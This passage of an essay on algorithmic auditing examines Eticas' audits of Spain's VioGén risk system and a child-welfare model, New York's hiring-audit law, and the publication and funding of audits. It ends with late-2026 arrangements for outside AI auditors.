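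Galdon-Clavell concedes in the checklist that none of the three answers settles whether a system should exist. Her practice is somewhat broader, because auditors using the checklist look for evidence that the owner considered alternatives to AI, and Eticas' *Robô Laura* states that the hospital audit assessed desirability as well as fairness. But Jennifer Cobbe, a Cambridge researcher, argued at the conference that even well-intentioned audits cannot fix inherently harmful systems, and that a democratic society has to decide which systems to prohibit.

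### Eticas's own interest

Eticas sells the audits that Galdon-Clavell recommends, and sometimes advertises them on the same page that explains why they are needed. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing algorithms* explains why algorithms are hard to scrutinise and then offers the services of Eticas Consulting. End-to-end auditing also has support outside Eticas. Marsh argues for it in *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems.

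The evidence that such audits work comes largely from Eticas itself, and the most striking evidence is the hardest to check. Readers can examine the method and results of the Robot Laura audit in the published report. The child-welfare report remains unpublished, so its figures rest on a summary that Galdon Clavell and Magaard wrote six years later. When the government announced the child-welfare model, Eticas publicly warned that it might act as a detector of poverty. The auditors later found that predicted risk rose as parents' education and municipal income fell, and concluded that the warning had been right. They may well be correct, but poorer children may also have been separated from their families more often, and nobody outside the project can examine the data to see how much of the pattern this explains.

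## Who must act on the findings: law, publication and funding

An auditor who finds a fault usually has no power to make anyone fix it, so Galdon-Clavell wants audits backed by a legal obligation. In September 2022 she told Renaissance Numérique that any AI system should have to undergo an audit with public results before entering the market. She described audits as only one part of the regulation that AI needs. Under her wording, a company could still publish a bad result and sell the system. Somebody would also have to decide which results should keep a system off the market.

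### What seatbelts have and audits lack

Galdon-Clavell defended the proposal with her seatbelt comparison, adding that current AI systems are like cars that also lack brakes. But governments can require seatbelts because engineers have agreed on what a belt must do. The US standard, for example, sets the force the webbing must withstand, so any competent laboratory can test a belt and get much the same result.

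Most AI audits have no such standard. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deb Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, conceded that the field had no professional code and no agreement on what makes an audit thorough, but thought the harm to people was too urgent to wait for a standard. The proposal called for an independent board to certify auditors and set standards, a national incident-reporting system, and a legal right for certified auditors to obtain data through a regulator.

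Starting without a standard is reasonable for outside investigators, who only need to show that something has gone wrong. It is riskier for a rule about entering the market, because a company could look for the most lenient auditor.

Diakopoulos points out that outsiders can examine a system before its launch only if the company invites them or the law requires it, which supports Galdon-Clavell's case for a legal duty. But she also wants auditors to judge systems by their outcomes, which an audit before launch can't do, and some effects appear only over a long period. By 2026 Galdon-Clavell and Magaard were asking for checks throughout a system's life.

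### Laws that nobody carries out

Galdon-Clavell told Renaissance Numérique that Europe already had strict oversight on paper. She said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to justify automated systems and assess their proportionality and impact, but "those things are not being done". Her criticism therefore covers this implementation gap in the law as well as voluntary ethics. If no regulator checks whether organisations have written impact assessments, the duty to write them has little more force than a company's promise to be fair.

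Galdon-Clavell gave no figures for how many organisations fail to comply, but she said the institutions responsible for oversight often lack the tools and resources for it. If that is why organisations fail to comply, a new law won't help much unless it comes with staff and money for oversight.

She had similar doubts about the draft AI Act, which sorted systems by risk and placed the heaviest duties on the high-risk ones. She welcomed the extra controls on some systems that had previously been considered harmless. But she thought the draft labelled many risky systems as low-risk and some harmless ones as high-risk, and was not detailed enough for technical staff to apply.

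Her proposal in that interview avoided the problem of sorting systems by risk because it covered every AI system. It would also have spread a small number of auditors across spam filters and child-welfare models alike. In 2026 she and Magaard asked for evaluation "proportionate to each system's power over people". That is more practical, but someone still has to judge how much power each system has, which raises the same problem.

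The Act's high-risk duties still do not apply. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date is more than five years after Galdon-Clavell's interview. Even once the duties apply, Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the providers of most listed high-risk systems outside biometrics assess their own compliance, which falls well short of an independent audit with public results.

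### VioGén and the officer who accepts the score

Galdon-Clavell gave the interview a few months after Eticas audited VioGén, which the Spanish police use to assess the risk that a man will attack the same woman again. The interior ministry launched it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. In the version Eticas examined, an officer taking a woman's report marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software added up their weights and assigned one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", and the level determined her police protection. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

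Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) describes how the organisation first approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after asking a member of parliament for help. Eticas offered a free, confidential internal audit. The ministry liked the idea but did not take it up, so in 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence.

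The auditors interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, surveyed seven lawyers and spoke to two representatives of the foundation. They also analysed public court records on 126 women who were killed by a current or former partner between 2009 and 2019 after reporting violence to the police.

More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it straight after an attack, and one had a panic attack during the questions and went to hospital. The full report says that 35% did not know their risk level, but the English summary, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, says that only 35% did. Eticas acknowledges that the percentages may not hold for other women, because the sample was small and came through a survivors' network. But an auditor looking only at the software would have missed the problem of questioning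 people in shock.

The court records can't show how often VioGén identifies a woman in danger. Of the 126 women, 71 had received no protection order, and the auditors counted these as cases that VioGén had rated as little or no risk. But the records show the outcome of the whole process, including the judge's decision, and don't contain the VioGén scores. They also leave out every woman who survived because VioGén rated her correctly and the police protected her.

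The same weakness affects the best-known result, that VioGén systematically gave lower scores to women without children. Among the women killed, 48% of those with children had received protection, compared with 29% of those without, a group of only 21. By the author's own calculation, using a simple statistical test, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if having children made no difference.

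Eticas also objected that the designers considered police resources when setting the thresholds between risk levels. Its conclusion that the system gives only as many "extreme" scores as resources allow goes too far. The share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from 5.8% in 2015 to 12.9% in 2021, which does not look like a fixed quota.

Officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, which is the most important figure for the question of responsibility. Eticas took it from a 2014 doctoral thesis, so it describes an older version of the system. Officers may have deferred to the software or agreed with it, and those who thought a score was too high had to keep it.

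Galdon-Clavell told Renaissance Numérique that accepting a score was easier for police officers because they did not have to justify it, so an overworked officer would tend to approve it even when they disagreed. She wants officers to write a report whether or not they accept the score, and wants the police to give them time for it. The officer would then be answerable for the decision, with the score as one piece of evidence. She says that requirements for a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an automated decision, often let that person blame the algorithm.

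The proposal requires little software work but a lot of police time. Spanish police received 70,723 reports of partner violence in the first half of 2021 alone, and officers in a hurry could paste in a standard sentence. A supervisor would have to read a sample of the justifications and compare them with what happened later.

### The ministry's response

The ministry gave its view of the audit during a dispute over Eticas's request for VioGén's technical specification, its anonymised data, any audits and any impact assessment. The ruling, Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), records both sides' arguments.

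The ministry said that it could not assess the data or scientific reliability of what it called a "supposed" external audit. Diakopoulos observes that an organisation can more easily dispute its responsibility when it can attack an audit's methods. The ministry had also refused to give Eticas data that would have allowed it to use better methods, citing public security and the risk that someone could identify the women.

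The ministry also denied that the relevant duties applied:

- Spanish law on automated administrative decisions did not require an audit, because VioGén did not make such decisions.
- The GDPR did not apply, because a separate law covers personal data that the police use to prevent crime.
- The ministry had done no impact assessment, because that law required one only for new or modified systems and VioGén dated from 2007.
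- VioGén was not AI but a "mere algorithm".

Eticas disputed these points. On the last one, it replied that the draft AI Act counted statistical techniques as AI, but the final Act dropped the list of techniques on which that reply depended. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues support the ministry's description of the version in use until 2024, saying in an academic poster that it relied on classical statistics.

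In August 2023 the transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the technical specification. It rejected the rest of the complaint because the ministry had stated that the other documents did not exist, and the council had no authority to decide whether they should. The ministry had therefore not done the kind of assessment that Galdon-Clavell said was missing. But the two sides disagreed about what the law required, which is a different problem from a regulator failing to enforce a clear duty.

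In February 2023, the conservative People's Party, then in opposition, also urged the government to commission an external audit, according to Grupo Popular en el Congreso's *Ana Vázquez insta al Gobierno a realizar una auditoría externa* (2023).

The ministry replaced the system with VioGén-2 in October 2024 (Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025), and a new police protocol followed in mid-2025. CCOO, a Spanish trade union confederation, notes that the protocol abolishes the "not appreciated" level, leaving four levels. Eticas had criticised that level because it made women who had dared to report a partner feel that the police did not believe them.

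This does not show that the audit caused the change. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) attributes the new protocol to seventeen years of professional experience and the need to combine earlier instructions. A new label also does not guarantee more protection, and the workload has grown. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that police were following 101,962 cases in 2024, 22.3% more than the year before.

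### New York's audit law

New York City has the kind of rule that Spain lacked. Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test their automated hiring tools for bias every year and to publish the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of covered employers published an audit.

The study they cite, *Null Compliance* by Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), supports the low number but does not show that the employers were "covered" by the law. The researchers checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, or 4.6%. The law gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall under it, so the researchers could not tell which of the other 373 were breaking it. Some may not have used such a tool.

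Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. The tools may have been fair by that measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. In New York, as with VioGén, the organisation that would have been audited first decided whether it needed an audit. A city could reduce this problem by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring algorithm and checking a sample of the answers.

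### Reports that stay in a drawer

The public learns nothing from even a good audit if its owner keeps it private. In March 2020, Eticas delivered its audit of the model that scored 3.9 million children, but the institutions that commissioned the audit never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on the recommendations, and assume the system is still running. Eticas's audit of a national job-matching algorithm in Latin America, done in 2020 and 2021 with records on more than 25,000 job seekers, is also unpublished. Of the three full audits the paper draws on, only the one of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, is public.

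They conclude that publication turns an audit into accountability, and that the unpublished child-welfare report "informed no one". The second claim is too strong, since the ministry received the report and may have used it. But families could not use it to challenge a decision, and other governments considering similar models could not learn from it.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard compare AI audits with medical trials. In 2005 medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before they could publish it, and registrations on the main US database tripled within two years. Among large, publicly funded heart trials, the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before mandatory registration to 8% afterwards. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The comparison is still useful because researchers who register a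 trial commit themselves before they know the result. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the same for audits, with a contract guaranteeing publication that is signed before there are any findings to suppress.

Some owners who would agree to a private audit will refuse one if the results must be published. Eticas itself offered the Spanish ministry a confidential audit of VioGén. An auditor can remove personal data and security details from the public version, but a bad result will still embarrass the owner. When audits are voluntary, the ones that matter most will therefore be hard to obtain.

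### Making funders pay for evaluation

Where no regulator requires audits, Galdon Clavell and Magaard turn to the institutions that pay for AI. They make five requests of funders:

- make independent evaluation a condition of the money, and include its cost in the project's budget;
- evaluate what systems do to people, with help from communities and local experts;
- add AI risk to the checks that funders already make on grantees and programmes;
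- guarantee publication in the contract;
- pay for open tools that do not depend on one company's model.

They say the same conditions would work in a development loan, a national budget or a public contract. A government buying a system could also demand incident reports and a clear statement of who is liable for harm. Buyers can refuse to pay, which gives them an advantage over regulators.

Judging by the sums involved, a few funding decisions could have a large effect. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that AI for development receives $350–600 million a year in dedicated funding, mostly from about a dozen institutions. To their knowledge, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition. The earlier Eticas study found that the EU did not attach its own ethical ambitions to its research funding either. One precedent for such a condition is the Equator Principles,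 under which banks have required borrowers since 2003 to assess the environmental and social effects of large projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit these rules with creating a new profession of assessors.

A funder has a reason to prefer a lenient audit, because a bad result reflects badly on its judgement. In the child-welfare case, the funder secured data that a less powerful outsider could hardly have obtained, but the report then disappeared. Funders can also affect the method. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that funding conditions have prevented Eticas from using a consistent method, and that it adapted its assessments for GIZ to that agency's needs. An auditor that hopes for another contract also has a reason to avoid offending the client.

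A guarantee of publication would help, but a funder could still choose a friendly auditor or a narrow question. It would be safer for funders to pay into a common pool and let a separate body choose the auditor and set the minimum scope. Raji's oversight board could do this. Funders also can't impose terms on a company that pays for its own system, so funding conditions can't replace a law.

### The auditor arrangements of late 2026

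Under a voluntary accord with the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are ready. The comparison between this accord and Galdon-Clavell's demands is the author's, not hers.

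Two of the companies have also let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

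The publication terms here are much better than those of the child-welfare audit. Their value will depend on how the companies use redaction, since outsiders cannot easily tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or an awkward finding. An evaluator could help by stating how much the company removed and whether it changed the conclusions.

The arrangements meet fewer of Galdon-Clavell's other demands. They depend on voluntary agreements with the companies, and the evaluators can report a problem but cannot stop a release. They also concentrate on the developers of the most advanced models. Galdon-Clavell and Magaard complain that the new AI safety institutes have the same focus and do not examine the systems that already allocate welfare or score children. None of these arrangements would require the Spanish interior ministry to open VioGén to an auditor.
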